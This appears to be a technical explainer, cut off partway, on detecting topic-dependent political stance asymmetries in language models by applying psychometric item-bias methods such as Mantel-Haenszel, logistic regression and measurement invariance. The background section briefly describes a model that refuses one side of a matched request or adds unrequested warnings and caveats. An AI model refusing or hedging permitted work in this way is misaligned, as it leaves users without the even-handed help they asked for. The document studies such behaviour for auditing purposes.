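# Detecting topic-dependent stance asymmetries in language models with item bias methods

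## Background: stance asymmetries and the idea of item bias

A stance asymmetry is a difference in how readily, fully or persuasively a language model argues two opposing positions on one topic. Auditors often look for one with matched requests, which are two prompts that are identical except that they ask for opposite sides. eWeek's *Anthropic*, a news article about one such audit, gives a pair on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US law that extended health insurance to millions of people and has been opposed by most Republican politicians. One prompt asks the model to argue that the law strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. A model with no stance asymmetry on this topic would produce two essays of about equal quality.

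At the extreme, the model writes one essay and refuses the other. Or it writes both, but gives one side three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, an example from *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Claude's developer, Anthropic. One essay may cite statistics and expert testimony while the other offers generalities, or one may argue with conviction while the other only summarizes the position. The essays can also differ in hedging. In *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes to its audit, Anthropic scores caveats separately from compliance, because a model can do everything the user asked and still add warnings and apologies.

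Checking the facts in each essay will not always reveal the problem. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that bias can lie in emphasis, omission or style even when every fact is correct. A one-sided essay is not evidence of bias by itself, since the user asked for one side. An auditor can see the asymmetry only by comparing the two answers.

### Why governments and developers care

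Developers have their own reasons to look for such differences. OpenAI wants people to trust ChatGPT as a tool for learning, and Anthropic argues that a model fails to respect its users' independence if it makes a more persuasive case for one side. Complaints of bias are also a potential high-profile business risk across the industry, according to Roytburg (2025) in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*.

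On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan, and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, turned the order into purchasing guidance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025),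 which gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their policies. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias evaluations, and OMB's example of a method is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", meaning matched requests.

In late 2026 these rules are in force, though agencies apply them differently. The Department of Energy (2026) issued purchasing instructions in May. In October a Pentagon procurement official sent out contract templates and reminded buyers that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, softened the language in a new contract clause that took effect on October 19. The clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" toward factual answers (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy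 for new contracts*). But the government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases biased output. Formal rulemaking is still to come, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. OMB's guidance lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

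Neither the order nor OMB's guidance defines a test that a model must pass, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* adds that the order's definition of bias relies on the government's own position on contested issues such as diversity programs. The dispute continues in Molloy's (2026) December 5 opinion column, *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, which attacks Vice President Vance's claim that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer.

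### Three explanations of a difference

Suppose an auditor sends the Affordable Care Act pair to a model and the "strengthens" essay comes out better. The gap could be due to chance, because chat models write a new answer each time and the quality can vary. The auditor can account for this by repeating the requests many times. If the gap remains, there are three possible explanations: the model favors one side of that topic, the audit's wording or scoring created the gap, or the two requests were never equal.

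A topic-specific lean is a stance asymmetry that persists when the auditor changes the wording, the answer format and the apparent identity of the person asking. It can arise without anyone intending it. The training text might simply contain more good essays on one side, or the people who rated the model's answers during training might have found one side's arguments more convincing. A lean that moves users toward one side is steering. Calling it deliberate steering requires evidence of intent, such as internal documents or the model's standing instructions, because an audit of outputs can show that a model favors a side but not why. This matters for the executive order, whose rule for developers covers judgments they encode intentionally.

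The gap is a prompt artifact if the wording of the audit's requests created it. A model may draw on quite different text when a prompt says "Obamacare", the nickname that the law's opponents made popular, instead of "Affordable Care Act". The order of the answer options, the language of the prompt, hints about the user's politics and the model's general answering habits can have similar effects. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of how political neutrality shifts with the prompting language, the "pro" side is whichever side the prompt asks the model to support, so it has no fixed political direction. A model that defends any policy more readily than it attacks one would look left-wing on the Affordable Care Act and right-wing on a Republican tax cut, even if it had no political lean.

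An audit's scoring method can also create or hide a gap. Most large audits use a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of answers on which two judges disagreed. In such a pair, one answer might be polite and neutral but never make the requested argument. OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes rated these pairs as even-handed and Claude did not, so whether the audit found an asymmetry in the same answers depended on the judge. The criteria matter too. Anthropic points out that a judge that compared only length would miss differences in persuasive language, while one that required "although" in the same position in both essays would fail nearly every model.

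The remaining explanation is that the two requests were not equally difficult, since even prompts that match word for word can set tasks of different difficulty. Someone defending the Affordable Care Act can point to the fall in the number of uninsured Americans, while someone attacking it might point to higher premiums for people who buy their own insurance. There is no reason to expect the evidence on each side to be equal in amount or strength. If the prompts asked for essays for and against the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, an honest writer would produce one strong essay and one weak one, and no sensible auditor would call that a political lean. Most political topics lie somewhere between that case and a pure clash of values, and people disagree about where. Axios reports that models focused on accuracy can look biased when the facts on a contested issue favor one side. Stanford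 political economist Andrew Hall raised a related worry with Stanford GSB, the university's business school, that users may hear a plain recital of facts as bias. He also warned that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo, which is also a slant.

The explanations call for different remedies. If the model favors one side, its developer can retrain it. If the wording or the judge causes the gap, the audit needs to be fixed, and retraining the model to pass it may do little for users. If the evidence itself favors one side, training the gap away could make the model less truthful, and the executive order's two principles then conflict.

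These explanations also make somewhat different predictions. A lean should persist when the prompt is reworded, unlike a prompt artifact. If one request is harder than the other, the asymmetry should also appear in other writers, including models with opposite politics. Agreement across models doesn't rule out a lean, though, because models learn from much of the same text and may share one. More than one explanation can also be true at once.

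### Item bias in exams

Psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational measurement, has long dealt with a similar problem. Suppose an arithmetic exam includes the question "How many balls does a cricketer bowl in four overs?" An over is six balls, so the answer is 24. A pupil who follows cricket will multiply six by four, but a pupil who is just as good at multiplication and has never seen a match won't know to use six. The question is harder for the second pupil for a reason unrelated to arithmetic.

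An item is one question, statement or request that a tester puts to a respondent. The latent trait is the unobserved quantity that the answers are supposed to reflect, in this case skill at arithmetic. Testers estimate it, usually from performance on the whole exam. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference between groups in their answers to an item after matching on the latent trait. *A DIF Primer* (2003), from ETS, the company that runs the GRE, describes DIF as occurring when people in different groups have about equal knowledge and skill but perform very differently on a question. Matching makes the comparison fair. The Center for Applied Linguistics (CAL, 2018) describes the usual procedure, which is to sort examinees into bands of equal estimated ability and compare the groups within each band.

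Impact is a real difference between groups in the latent trait itself, though some authors use the word more loosely for any observed gap in results. Impact and DIF can differ widely, as an invented example shows. In School A, three quarters of the pupils are strong at arithmetic and one quarter are weak. In School B, the proportions are reversed. Only the pupils in School B grew up with cricket.

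| Share answering correctly | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, strong pupils | 80% | 80% |
| Ordinary question, weak pupils | 40% | 40% |
| Ordinary question, all pupils | 70% | 50% |
| Cricket question, strong pupils | 60% | 80% |
| Cricket question, weak pupils | 20% | 40% |
| Cricket question, all pupils | 50% | 50% |

School A is 20 points ahead on the ordinary question, but pupils of equal ability do equally well at both schools, so the gap is all impact. The schools tie on the cricket question even though it is biased against School A. At every level of ability, School A's pupils score 20 points lower on it than pupils at the other school, but they are better at arithmetic overall, which offsets the difference. We therefore can't tell whether a question has item bias just by checking whether the schools' raw scores differ.

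*Differential Item Functioning*, a textbook chapter, lists three possible sources of an observed gap: a true difference in ability, items that measure something unintended (such as knowledge of cricket), and irrelevant circumstances such as testing conditions. Only the last two are bias. DIF is a reason to examine a question, but it doesn't prove that the question is biased. If the exam were meant to test knowledge of cricket, the same 20 points would be appropriate. According to *Sensitivity and accessibility*, reviewers at ETS check questions for offensive or stereotyped content before DIF analysis.

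The idea roughly carries over to language models. The respondents are models, the items are political statements or requests, and the latent trait might be a model's general position between left and right. Suppose one company's models make a better case for the Affordable Care Act than another's. If they also make a better case for everything else on the left, the difference is impact. If the two companies' models have the same general lean and still differ on this law, the item shows DIF. Finding DIF does not show whether the cause is the topic, such as a lean on healthcare, or the request, such as a phrase that one company's models happen to handle badly.

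### Why an average can hide a lean

Many audits report a model's politics as a single position. *MillStone* (2025), a paper on how open models are to opposing arguments, describes several that place models on a political spectrum using multiple-choice quizzes in the style of the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire. A single position can be accurate as an average and still hide differences between topics that a user would notice. Suppose an auditor scores ten topics from −5, where the model argues the left's side much better, to +5, where it argues the right's side much better. One model scores 0 on all ten. Another scores −3 on five topics, including healthcare, and +3 on the other five. Both average zero, but the second model would argue the left's side better when a user asks about the Affordable Care Act.

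Counting the share of even-handed pairs avoids this cancellation, because a pair that favors the left and a pair that favors the right both count as failures. But the share doesn't show how the failures are distributed across topics. With 100 topics and ten pairs on each, a score of 95% leaves 50 uneven pairs, which could be scattered at random or could be all the pairs on five topics. The score also depends on how pairs are weighted. Anthropic gave all its pairs equal weight, and acknowledged that an ideal evaluation might weight topics by how much they matter to the public. A total can also blend different kinds of behavior. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat rival countries in international conflicts, cautions that its aggregate score combines differences in the substance of the answers with differences in whether the model engages at all.

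Reporting every topic separately helps, but each topic score should also be compared with the model's average. A score of −2 on healthcare reflects a general lean if the model also averages −2, but a departure from its usual stance if it averages +2. Formal tests for item bias build on this comparison by checking whether respondents with the same overall standing still differ on one item.

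## How tests for item bias work

Two respondents with the same overall standing can answer an item differently by chance, so a tester needs to know how often people with that standing should give each answer. An item response model calculates these probabilities from the respondent's latent trait, θ, and a few numbers that describe the item.

Suppose a polling firm puts yes-or-no statements about economic policy to two groups of people, and θ stands for how far left a person is on the economy. The reference group, the baseline for comparison, reads the English original. The focal group, whose answers the firm is worried about, reads a translation. One item is "The government should guarantee everyone health insurance", and the firm suspects that the translated word for "guarantee" sounds more heavy-handed than the English one.

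### Item response models

The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability of a yes as:

P(yes | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter b is the item's location, the value of θ at which a respondent has a 50% chance of saying yes. On an exam, b is the item's difficulty. In the survey, it is how far left someone has to be before they are more likely to say yes than no.

The parameter a is the slope, and it determines how sharply the item separates people on either side of b. With b = 1 and a = 1, someone at θ = 0 says yes 27% of the time and someone at θ = 2 says yes 73% of the time. Doubling a moves those figures to 12% and 88%. Thissen, in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, describes a as a regression coefficient: each extra unit of θ adds a to the log odds of a yes. (The odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of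 a no.)

Since θ has no natural unit, analysts usually set its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in one of the groups. If all the items share one slope, they differ only in b, and the model is called the Rasch model.

Many surveys offer more than two answers, such as disagree, neutral and agree. For these, Eiji Muraki's generalized partial credit model of 1992 numbers the answers from 0 to m and gives each step between neighboring answers its own location:

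P(X = k | θ) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m))

where z_0 = 0 and z_k = a(θ − b_1) + … + a(θ − b_k)

Here b_k is the value of θ at which answers k − 1 and k are equally likely, and a is again the slope. Suppose a = 1, b_1 = −1 and b_2 = 1. A respondent at θ = 0 then disagrees 21% of the time, is neutral 58% of the time and agrees 21% of the time. At θ = 1, which equals b_2, neutral and agree are equally likely, at 47% each. With only two possible answers, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model.

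### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

In the late 1970s the psychometrician Frederic Lord defined an item as biased if its curve differs between two groups. Since a and b determine the curve, a tester can look for DIF by checking whether a and b are the same in both groups.

DIF is uniform if only b differs between the groups. If the health insurance item has a = 1 in both versions, but b = 0 in English and b = 1 in translation, the focal group is less likely to say yes at every value of θ. The gap is constant in log odds but not in percentages. At θ = 0, the reference group says yes 50% of the time and the focal group 27%. At θ = 2, the figures are 88% and 73%.

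DIF is non-uniform if the slope a differs between groups. A vague translation might lower the slope, because left-wing and right-wing readers would be less sure what they were agreeing to and so answer more alike. The gap between the two language groups then changes with θ and can reverse. Left-wing readers of the translation would say yes less often than left-wing readers of the English, while right-wing readers would say yes more often.

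### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The most widely used test, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, doesn't need an item response model. Medical statisticians developed it in the 1950s to compare groups of patients while holding a factor such as age constant, and Holland and Thayer (1986) applied it to exams in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*. For a questionnaire, the tester sorts people into strata with similar total numbers of yes answers. Within each stratum, the tester counts how many people in each group said yes to the item under study.

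A real analysis may use a stratum for every possible total, but two are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Stratum | Reference: yes | Reference: no | Focal: yes | Focal: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low total | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| High total | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

In the low stratum, the reference group's odds of a yes are 40/60, or 0.67, and the focal group's are 20/80, or 0.25. The ratio of the two is 2.67. In the high stratum the odds are 4 and 1.5, and the ratio is again 2.67. The test pools the strata into a common odds ratio:

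α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

In each stratum, A and B are the reference group's yes and no counts, C and D are the focal group's, and N is the total. The numerator is 40 × 80/200 + 80 × 40/200 = 32, and the denominator is 60 × 20/200 + 20 × 60/200 = 12, so α is 2.67. A value of 1 would mean no DIF.

Chance could produce some gap even if the translation were perfect. The low stratum has 60 yes answers and the high one has 140. Because the two groups are the same size, about 100 of these 200 answers should come from the reference group, but 120 do. The test subtracts 0.5 from the difference of 20 as a small correction, squares the result and divides by the variance of the count, about 21.1, to give 18.0. If there were no DIF, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

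ETS converts the odds ratio into an index of size, −2.35 ln(α), which is −2.3 in this example. A negative value means that the item works against the focal group, which here means that the focal group is less likely to say yes. The factor of 2.35 puts the result on ETS's long-standing scale for item difficulty. ETS usually classifies DIF as large if the index is at least 1.5 in absolute value and significantly greater than 1, and as negligible if it is below 1 in absolute value or not significantly different from zero. With a standard error of about 0.54, the health insurance item counts as large. These cutoffs are conventions, and Zwick (2012) reexamined how strict they are in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*.

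An index in log odds is hard to picture. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, explain that ETS uses the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to detect DIF and a second procedure, standardization, to describe it. Standardization averages the gaps in percentages across strata, giving more weight to strata with more focal-group members. For the health insurance item, the result is −20 percentage points. The cricket question had the same percentages, with School B as the reference group, so it would get the same result as the health insurance item on both measures.

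The test can miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose we swap the two groups' answers in the low stratum, so that the reference group says yes 20 times in 100 and the focal group 40, and leave the high stratum unchanged. The odds ratios are now 0.375 and 2.67, the common odds ratio is 22/22 = 1, and the ETS index is zero. The item works very differently in the two groups, but the differences cancel. For uniform DIF, however, Kondratek and Grudniewska (2014), in *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection*, found in simulations that this simple method was more reliable than a test based on item response models.

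A subtler weakness is that the total score only approximates θ. Under the Rasch model, people with the same total are comparable, and Holland and Thayer showed that items with identical curves in both groups will then pass the test. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) showed that this doesn't hold for item response models in general. If slopes vary between items and the groups differ in θ, the test can report DIF on an item whose curve is the same for both groups, so large impact can be mistaken for DIF.

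### Logistic regression

In 1990 Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed a regression that can pick up both kinds of DIF. With terms for both, the equation is:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

P is the probability of a yes, S is the person's total score, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. If β₂ is not zero and β₃ is zero, the groups differ by the same amount at every score, which is uniform DIF. If β₃ is not zero, the difference depends on the score, which is non-uniform DIF.

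The tester fits the equation first with the score alone, then adds the group, and then adds the group-by-score term. Each fit has a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted equation assigns to the observed answers. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding one or both terms. At the 5% level, it is significant above 3.84 for one added term, as in the Mantel-Haenszel test, and above 5.99 for two.

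In the original survey example, coding the low stratum as 0 and the high stratum as 1 gives β₁ = 1.79, β₂ = −0.98 and β₃ = 0. Adding the group term produces a statistic of 19.3, and then adding the group-by-score term contributes nothing. This agrees with the Mantel-Haenszel test, since exp(0.98) is 2.67. In the swapped example, the group term contributes nothing on its own, but the group-by-score term produces a statistic of 19.3, so the regression detects the DIF that the common odds ratio missed.

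With enough respondents, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so testers also look at how much the extra terms improve the equation's predictions. Jodoin and Gierl suggested in 2001 that DIF is negligible if the extra terms raise R², a measure of explained variation, by less than 0.035, and large if they raise it by more than 0.07.

The approach is easy to extend. In *Detection of Uniform and Non-Uniform Differential Item Functioning by Item Focussed Trees*, Berger and Tutz (2015) point out that the usual version requires the tester to define groups in advance, which is awkward for a variable like age. Their algorithm tries many ways to split the respondents and keeps a split only if it reveals a significant difference on an item. For answers with more than two ordered categories, *Differential Item Functioning* covers lordif, which combines ordinal logistic regression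 with an item response model.

### Comparing nested item response models

A third kind of test estimates θ within the model, so it doesn't rely on the total score. In 1986 Thissen, Lynne Steinberg and Meg Gerrard combined the two-parameter model with likelihood-ratio tests, and later papers developed the method. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of anchor items, which are items that the tester assumes to be free of DIF, and give each of them the same a and b in both groups.
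2. Set the mean of θ to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in the reference group, and let the model estimate both for the focal group. This allows for impact.
3. Fit a constrained model in which the item under study also has the same a and b in both groups.
4. Fit a freer model in which that item has its own a and b in each group.
5. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods.

The models are nested, meaning the constrained one is a special case of the freer one. The freer model therefore always fits at least as well, and the statistic tests whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. Freeing both a and b adds two parameters, so the threshold is 5.99 again. If the result is significant, the tester can free a and b separately to find which one differs.

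Thissen illustrates the method with 76 words from a spelling test that 1,000 college students took. Men found "shrapnel", "grenade" and "artillery" easier than women of equal overall spelling ability did, and women found "velveteen", "opal" and "cherish" easier. The statistic was 46.0 for "shrapnel" and 70.6 for "velveteen". After a correction for the number of statistical tests, 18 words showed DIF. No word showed signs of a difference in slope between men and women, so all the DIF was uniform.

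A Wald test addresses the same question by dividing the difference between the groups' estimates by its standard error. It gave nearly the same results on the spelling data, missing only "tableaux". The difference in b and the area between the two groups' curves are both natural effect sizes.

The same approach works for items with ordered answers, but with more parameters. In the generalized partial credit model, the tester lets the slope and all the step locations differ between groups. Penfield, Gattamorta and Childs recommend looking at each step separately. A translation could make people less likely to choose "agree" over "neutral" without affecting how they choose between "disagree" and "neutral", and a single result for the whole item wouldn't show this.

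### Measurement invariance

Factor analysts arrived at the same problem from another direction. They began in the 1930s by studying whether a set of tests reflects the same underlying abilities when the set of tests or the population changes. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*, his presidential address to the Psychometric Society, related that work to item bias through a general definition, which he credited to Gideon Mellenbergh:

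F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the set of observed answers, w is the latent trait, v is the group, and F is the distribution of the answers. Measurement invariance holds if the equation is true for every value of x, w and v. This means that people with the same level of the latent trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

Invariance is a stricter condition than equal average scores among equally qualified people. Suppose that equally qualified applicants from two groups have the same expected score on an entrance test, but that scores in one group vary more. As Meredith points out, equally qualified people then have different chances of admission depending on their group. Invariance between two groups also doesn't guarantee invariance between their subgroups. For example, a test might be invariant between men and women, but not between younger and older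 women.

In practice, researchers usually test a narrower version with a factor model, in which each answer is a straight-line function of the trait:

x = τ + λθ + ε

The intercept τ is the expected answer when θ is 0, the loading λ is how much the answer changes with θ, and ε is what remains. Researchers then add constraints one level at a time:

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What one can then compare |
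|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait varies and relates to other traits |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Also the variance of ε | Observed averages and variances |

Suppose the polling firm replaces yes and no with a scale from 1 to 7. If the loading is 1 in English and 0.5 in translation, a one-unit difference in θ changes the answer by a full point in English but only half a point in translation. Metric invariance fails, and the firm can't compare how strongly economic views relate to, say, trust in government in the two groups. If the loadings are equal but the translation lowers everyone's answers by half a point, the firm can make that comparison, but it can't compare the groups' averages because the focal group will look more right-wing than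 it is.

The levels of invariance roughly correspond to the two kinds of DIF. A loading plays the role of the slope a, and an intercept plays the role of the location b, so non-uniform DIF violates metric invariance and uniform DIF violates scalar invariance. The two approaches differ mainly in procedure. Thissen notes that factor analysts test one type of parameter across all the items at once, while DIF analysts test the items one by one. He also shows that authors have used "weak" and "strong" invariance for different levels, so "metric" and "scalar" are safer terms.

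### How much misfit is too much?

Researchers compare each level with the one before it, usually with a chi-square difference test. The test's degrees of freedom are those of the constrained model minus those of the unconstrained one (Cheung, 2025, *Measurement Invariance*). Meredith, for example, analyzed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, and found an acceptable fit only if he let some intercepts differ by sex. Requiring the underlying abilities to account for all sex differences added eight degrees of freedom and raised chi-square from 143.3 to 191.1, an increase of 47.8, when anything above 15.5 would have been significant. One of the differences was on a test of general information, which Meredith attributed to the men in his sample having had more education.

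Like other significance tests, the chi-square test rejects models over tiny differences when the sample is large, so researchers rely on fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, with 1 as the best score. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, with 0 as the best score. Following a simulation study by Hu and Bentler (1999), many researchers call a model acceptable if its CFI is at least about 0.95 and its RMSEA is at most about 0.06. To move up a level, they commonly require that CFI fall by no more than 0.01 (Cheung and Rensvold, 2002) and that RMSEA rise by less than 0.015 (Chen, 2007).

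Critics mainly object to treating the cutoffs for these indices as universal. In 2004 Marsh, Hau and Wen warned against overgeneralizing Hu and Bentler's results, which came from particular models and conditions. The same misspecification can produce a different CFI if the items have stronger loadings or there are more of them. Rutkowski and Svetina later found that the usual limits were too strict for testing metric invariance across many groups, and suggested allowing CFI to fall by 0.02. More recently, McNeish and Wolf have argued for simulating new cutoffs for each model.

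A fit index describes the whole questionnaire, so it may miss bias on a single topic. One badly biased item among 50 may hardly affect it. Passing the 0.01 rule is decent evidence that group averages are comparable, but weak evidence that no item has DIF.

If full invariance fails, the researcher can look for the items responsible and let only their parameters differ between groups, which leaves partial invariance. Cheung lists several ways to find these items, including modification indices, which estimate how much dropping a given constraint would improve the model's fit. Some methodologists accept comparisons based on partial invariance. Widaman and Reise reported in 1997 that many experts did not, because the remaining items may no longer define the same trait in both groups.

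### Choosing and purifying the anchors

All these methods need to hold something constant across groups. The Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression hold the total score constant, and the item response test holds the anchor items constant. If the anchor items have DIF, the results will be wrong.

Suppose the survey has ten items, and the translation makes four of them harder to agree with by one unit of θ. The firm doesn't know which four, so it uses the average of all ten as its anchor, which has shifted by 0.4. The four affected items now appear to have shifted by only 0.6, and the other six appear to have shifted by 0.4 in the opposite direction. With a large enough sample, all ten items will show significant DIF.

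Purification is meant to fix this. Lord's 1980 version runs the analysis once, drops the items that show DIF, estimates θ again from the rest and retests every item. In the example, if the firm drops the four items with the largest apparent DIF, the other six form a clean anchor and the second round gives the right answer. In an early application, Lord compared Black and white students on 85 items from the SAT, the US college admission test, and found significant differences on 46 of them. He then estimated θ from the 32 items that differed least, retested all 85 and found differences on 38. Thissen adds that both figures were probably too high, because Lord's software treated its estimates of θ as exact.

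Purification works only if most of the items are sound. If the translation had affected six of the ten items, the average would have shifted by 0.6. The six bad items would appear to be off by 0.4 and the four good ones by 0.6, so the firm would drop the good ones. The second round would then find large DIF in only the four good items. Even in less extreme cases, purification isn't guaranteed to help. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, tested the common assumption that purifying the matching score always makes DIF results more accurate, and concluded that the effect is more complicated.

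Most items on a carefully edited exam are usually sound, but other questionnaires can be much worse. In *Item focussed Trees for the Identification of Items in Differential Item Functioning*, Tutz and Berger (2018) write that item-by-item tests assume all the items other than the one being tested are free of DIF, and that this typically isn't true. They analyzed the answers of 1,075 university students in Bavaria to a general knowledge quiz from the German magazine *Der Spiegel* and found DIF on 21 of the 45 questions. For example, women did better than equally knowledgeable men at identifying a blackbird and worse at recognizing the head of Mercedes-Benz.

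There are several alternatives to purification. In 2009, Carol Woods suggested testing each item against all the others and using the 10% to 20% with the smallest statistics as the anchor. Regularized methods estimate every item's DIF at once, with a penalty that shrinks small differences to exactly zero. Robust methods treat DIF items as outliers and give them little or no weight. One robust method worked well in simulations until about half the items had DIF. On the spelling test, the regularized, robust, Wald and likelihood-ratio methods agreed on 11 words, including "shrapnel" and "velveteen", and disagreed on others, which suggests that their results are more dependable for large DIF than for borderline cases.

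Testers can also choose anchors by their content. Thissen, Steinberg and Howard Wainer recommended in 1993 using expert judgment as well as statistics, though Thissen concedes that testers rarely choose anchors on theoretical grounds. Two studies of psychology scales translated from English into Mandarin chose them this way. A panel of experts picked the item that best represented each trait. The researchers then added to the anchor any items that showed no DIF relative to it, and repeated this until only items with DIF remained. Only one or two items showed DIF on some scales, but almost all did on others, which suggests that the traits those scales measured didn't exist in the same form in both cultures.

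### Why DIF is relative to the anchors

The need for anchors comes from the models themselves, so a better algorithm or a larger sample would not remove it. In the Rasch model, the probability of a yes depends only on θ − b, so adding 1 to every person's θ and to every item's b leaves every probability the same. A tester can therefore use the answers to estimate how hard the items are relative to each other, but not how hard any one item is. With two groups, the tester can shift each group's scale separately without changing any probability, so the answers alone can't determine how the two scales line up.

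Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, demonstrate the consequence with an invented arithmetic test. Pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school answer three items. Item 1 is the subtraction 365 − 277, item 2 requires knowing that multiplication comes before addition, and item 3 involves fractions. The difference in difficulty between items 2 and 3 is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of item 1 relative to them differs by 1.5 units between the groups.

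Two readings fit the data equally well, because they are the same model with different items chosen as anchors. In the first, items 2 and 3 are the anchors and item 1 has DIF, since it is 1.5 units harder for secondary pupils. This reading has the advantage of requiring DIF in only one item. In the second, item 1 is the anchor and items 2 and 3 are each 1.5 units easier for secondary pupils. The curriculum suggests the second reading, since pupils in both groups have learned to subtract, but secondary pupils have had more practice with fractions and the order of operations.

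The choice changes the estimated difference in average ability between the groups by 1.5 units, which could determine whether the groups appear to differ at all. In the paper's illustration, half of the secondary pupils reach a pass mark under one choice and about 10% under the other.

Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, conclude that testers should stop treating differential item functioning (DIF) as a property of single items. They test pairs instead, because the data can show that the distance between two items has changed. Items that keep their distances form a cluster, and any cluster could serve as the anchor. They also show that the results of three standard methods can be unstable, using six items answered by 2,768 Dutch student teachers. After two items with DIF were removed, an item that had looked sound showed DIF, and two others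 no longer did.

The usual defense of item-level tests is that only a minority of items have DIF, so the largest cluster must be free of it. Bechger and Maris reply that this is an opinion that no data can confirm or refute. It also implies that an item could have DIF in one test but not in another where most items are like it. Their objection seems logically right, but the assumption is often sensible. If 38 of 40 carefully reviewed exam questions have the same difficulty relative to each other in both groups and the other two don't fit the pattern, few people would conclude that the 38 are biased.

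Later methods make the assumption more explicit but still rely on it. In *Anchor Point Selection*, Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) align the two groups' scales using the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They choose the alignment that makes the differences between the groups most unequal across items, with a lot of DIF on a few items and little on the rest. In the arithmetic test, the first reading leaves differences of 1.5, 0 and 0, which give a Gini index of 0.67. The second leaves 0, 1.5 and 1.5, which give an index of 0.33. The method would therefore select the first reading, against the curriculum experts' judgment.

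Real data don't always have a clear majority. Bechger and colleagues compared 12-year-olds who took a 15-item section of an intelligence test on a computer with others who took it on paper. The items looked identical in both formats, but their relative difficulties differed significantly. The items appeared to fall into three clusters, of seven, five and three, so even the largest contained fewer than half of them. Thissen describes another case, in which clinicians rated adolescents and adults on nine criteria for borderline personality disorder. All nine showed DIF relative to their own average. Adults scored higher on four, such as feelings of emptiness, and adolescents scored higher on five, such as impulsivity. It makes little sense to call either set biased, because the nine criteria seem to reflect two traits that change differently with age.

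Meredith similarly argued that item bias probably depends on latent variables that are irrelevant to the test's purpose. An item that draws on a second trait will show DIF whenever the groups differ in that trait. As with the cricket question, we can't tell from the answers alone whether that trait is irrelevant.

If a translation made every statement in the survey one unit harder to agree with, the distances between items wouldn't change, and the focal group would look one unit more right-wing. Bechger and colleagues note that a uniform shift in difficulty can't be distinguished from a difference in average ability. To separate the two, the polling firm would need information from outside the answers. It could, for instance, randomly assign bilingual people to the English or the translated version. The two groups would then have the same average θ apart from chance, so a gap across all the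 items would have to come from the translation.

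## Applying item bias tests to chat models

An auditor of chat models has to choose what to treat as respondents, what to treat as items and which groups to compare, whereas the polling firm already knew all three. These choices determine what a DIF result means.

### Choosing the respondents

The closest equivalent to a person taking a test is a model. An auditor could send the same political requests to many models, estimate a θ for each one and look for requests that different kinds of model answer differently even when their θ is the same. But item response models need many respondents. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 43 models, which would be a tiny sample for an exam.

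*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes one problem with small samples. If every model above a certain θ passes an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, so the estimate of the slope a does not converge. This can easily happen by chance with ten models, but it is very unlikely with a thousand.

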